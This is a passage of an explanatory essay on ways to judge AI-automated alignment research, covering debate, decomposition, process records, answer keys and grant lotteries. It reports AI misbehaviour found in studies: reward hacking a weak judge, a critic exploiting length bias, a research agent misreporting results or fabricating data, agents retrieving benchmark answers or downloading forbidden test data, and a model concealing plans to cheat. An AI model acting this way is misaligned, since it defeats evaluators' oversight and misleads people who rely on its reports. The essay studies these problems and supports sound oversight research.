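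Judging finished answers is easier than supervising a system that is learning to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They used the correct answers only to measure the results. When the judge worked alone, its approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

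Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers, but this is a small gain of about two percentage points. Staying near the peak is more useful than that gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy is highest and stop training there.

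The method needed careful tuning, though. At first the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this for maths problems. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the limit also stops a critic from explaining a complicated flaw, and many flaws in research papers are complicated. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes instead that the systems work together to narrow their disagreement to a point that a weaker judge can check.

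### False arguments with no visible flaw

A debate can reach the wrong verdict even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose Alice defends a new AI system with an argument of 200 steps, all of which have to be true. One step is false, but neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has only a 1 in 200 chance of picking the false one. Alice will almost certainly win the exchange, and the false conclusion will stand.

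This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. Their solution changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the *prover*, divides the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
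4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Bob no longer has to find the false step and can instead give every step a 99.5% probability of being true, which is reasonable for each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 200 are true is only 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. To win, Alice has to show where Bob's estimates are wrong, but Alice doesn't know where the false step is either.

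Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can win too, if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims hardly affect the conclusion. The 200-step argument is not stable, because lowering the probability of every step from 100% to 99.5% would lower the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. The protocol would therefore reject the argument whether or not it was sound.

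Rejecting a sound safety argument is usually a less serious mistake than accepting a false one. But it could still be serious if the best available arguments for a system's safety are long and depend on every step being correct.

The result is a theorem, not an experimental finding, and its guarantee depends on how well the assumptions fit real research. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error. Even a proof that experts can check line by line may contain a mistake that its authors miss at first.

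Most of these protocols also assume that a person can judge the final subclaim correctly. Bowkis and colleagues object that some subquestions will be as fuzzy as the original. Their example is deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next AI agent is scheming. A wrong answer could undermine every safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

Decomposition may be worthwhile if each subquestion is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls it an open question which tasks people can usefully break up. Someone also has to combine the answers, and existing protocols don't include a method for doing so when the answers share uncertain assumptions.

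### Training on questions that have answers

Another option is to train an AI system on research questions with known answers and hope that it also becomes good at questions without them. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe training a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest.

Some skills carry over between fields. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* trained small models to predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark. These models outperformed much larger general models and kept some of their advantage outside natural-language processing, the field they were trained on.

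*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on maths and code with training on open-ended requests. Rewards from an automatic checker improved maths and code, but their effect on open-ended tasks levelled off. Further progress on those tasks needed a reward model trained on preferences, so it still depended on somebody's opinion of the work. Training with this reward model also helped with maths and code, which means skill carried over better from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than the other way round.

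Training a system on existing honesty tests could teach it to recognise honesty, or just to predict the test results. Because the scores come from those tests, both skills do equally well on every scored question. They lead to different answers only where the tests are wrong. A system that had learned to predict the AI judge in the deception paper would correctly forecast that the judge would mark 10% of conversations as deceptive, even if it could not detect whether the seller was honest.

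In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests testing, one difficulty level at a time, whether training on easier problems transfers to harder ones. Suppose people can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it did well, that would be some evidence that training on easier problems also works for level 3.

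That evidence is weaker if level 3 calls for a different kind of thinking. One method in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment helped with maths but hurt performance on code, even though both tasks had known answers. The step from questions with a score to questions without one may be larger still. Bowkis and colleagues add that current models' good writing is poor evidence that such a step works, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and developers have trained models on those judgements.

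### Looking at how the work was done

Carlsmith distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which judges the work itself, from *process-focused* evaluation, which judges how the work was produced. Most real judgements mix the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing such a story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a check that catches a colleague's honest mistakes may miss bugs that someone hid on purpose.

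If an AI system is scheming, its behaviour on tasks people can check and the signs found in its internals are both weaker evidence. The system could do honest work wherever it expects people to check, and a very capable one might learn to hide its intentions from tools that inspect its internals.

Developers can also keep a full record of what the system did. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two automated research systems on data with some deliberately mislabelled examples. With a fifth of the test labels wrong, a sound method should score about 80%, but one system reported 100% in two runs. It had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers did not always say so.

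The same study asked an AI model to detect four faults in finished projects:

- choosing unsuitable benchmarks
- letting test data leak into training
- reporting a misleading measure
- picking the best result after seeing the test scores

Given only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault.

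Records are of limited use if nobody can search them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes evaluators who spent hours tracing what one automated research system had really optimised for, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *DiscoveryAgent* with organised records and an AI auditor that searches them. They gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in an AI-written paper. Four had only the paper and its code, and one of their 21 reported findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the records and the auditor, and 14 of their 33 findings matched.

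That is a large difference for such a small group, but the test doesn't show how much of it came from the auditor and how much from the records. The test also suited the method, because every planted error misrepresented something in the code or logs.

A full record of the deception project would show the other 19 training methods, but not whether misleading a car buyer in a role-play is a good model of the deception that worries safety researchers. Records may also become less informative if developers train systems to produce records that look good. This happened with written reasoning when OpenAI penalised a model for planning to cheat.

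### Making a substitute answer key

Testing any of these methods still requires questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking some from research completed after a model's training data ends. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from the first half of a project and see whether it continues the work as well as people did. When Wen and colleagues tested predictions about competing ideas, they similarly required at least one idea in each pair to be newer than the model's training data.

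Such a key leaves out most abandoned projects and all work whose importance will take decades to appear. Evaluators also have to keep it from any agent that can search the internet. Queen and colleagues had to exclude a rival system from one comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers online. An earlier run of their own system had downloaded test data despite instructions not to.

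When only experts can judge a task, researchers can give non-experts AI help and see how closely their verdicts match the experts'. In the deception example, students could judge the paper with a critic's help, and the verdicts of specialists in language models could serve as the answer key. If the specialists all overlook the same flaw, however, students who spot it will be marked wrong. Leike also warned that such tests will stop working once AI systems produce research that no available expert can judge.

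Planted flaws offer a third kind of answer key. Leike pointed out that we can be fairly sure a deliberately damaged answer is worse than the original, even without knowing how good the original is. Making the damage realistic is difficult. The errors in Litvak's first set were so obvious that the models found nearly all of them, and nobody knows how closely the final set resembles the errors in real papers.

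Litvak considers using planted errors to estimate how many real ones reviewers miss:

real errors of a given type ≈ errors found / share of planted errors of that type found.

If reviewers find seven real statistical errors in a set of papers and catch 70% of planted ones, the papers probably contain about ten real errors. But if they find no real omissions and catch none of the planted ones, dividing the number found by the catch rate gives 0/0. The method therefore can't estimate how many errors there are of a kind that no reviewer can see.

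### Drawing lots for grants

Research funders have to spend each year's budget, so they can't wait for a better way to judge applications. Some now use a *partial lottery*. Reviewers first reject the weak applications and may pick a few outstanding ones to be funded outright. The funder then draws lots among the applications that reviewers can't reliably tell apart.

Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a survey of people who applied between 2013 and 2019, 63% of the 126 who replied found the lottery acceptable and 25% did not. Only 40% favoured lotteries for other kinds of grant. Most also said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, which counts against the hope that it would save researchers time.

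The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when applications near the funding line are too close to separate. The British Academy began a lottery trial for small grants in 2022 and reported more diversity among applicants and winners, though a comparison with earlier years can't show that the lottery caused this. Neither example shows whether lotteries lead to better research.

A simple model suggests that lotteries do little harm but don't improve the average quality of what funders choose. In the model, a funder has 100 applications for 20 grants, and reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.58 with true quality, the figure given earlier for four reviewers who share some bias.

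| How the funder chooses | Average quality of funded projects, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| The 20 highest scores | 0.81 |
| The ten highest scores, plus ten drawn by lot from the next 20 | 0.76 |
| All 20 by lot | 0.00 |

As long as reviewers' scores contain some information, ignoring them can't improve the average quality of funded research. A partial lottery lowers that quality only slightly because scores near the funding line contain so little information. It also reduces the influence of reviewers' shared biases on close decisions and lets panels stop arguing over differences too small to be meaningful. But reviewers still decide which applications enter the draw, so a bias strong enough to keep an unusual idea out does as much harm as before.

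Lotteries also let funders measure the effect of a grant. Winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance, so a funder that follows both groups can estimate what the money added. Ordinary grant records can't show what would have happened without the grant, because the winners had better scores to begin with. The funder still has to wait for the results and decide how to measure them.

### Which obstacles the proposals address

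| Proposal | Delay | Disagreement | Taste | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and debate | No help | Settle some disputes of fact | Little help | Expose flaws that the critic can find and the judge can confirm |
| Decomposition | No help | Shows which subquestion people disagree about | Little help | Helps if people judge the parts better than the whole |
| Training on scorable questions | Replaces some waiting with a forecast | Provides a consistent judge, not necessarily a correct one | Can improve forecasts but not settle values | May copy errors in the scores |
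| Examining the process | No help | Gives everyone the same record | Little help | Exposes unreported steps but not shared assumptions |
| Substitute answer keys | Use cases that are already settled | Show which judges are more accurate | Test forecasts only | Miss errors that whoever made the key shares |
| Partial lotteries | No help | Stop tiny differences from deciding | Give less popular tastes more of a chance | Reduce bias in close decisions only |

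These methods help most with disagreement, because much of it comes from facts that one side has missed. Differences in values remain even when everyone has the same facts, and the most a lottery can do is stop one set of values from winning every time. Forecasts can be used while the consequences of research are still unknown, but someone still has to wait to find out whether the forecasts were good.

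Systematic error is the hardest kind to deal with, because testing for it takes a judge who doesn't share it. Litvak's results suggest combining critics that make different mistakes, since different models together caught far more errors than any one of them. Together they still missed seven errors, which Litvak could count only by having planted them.
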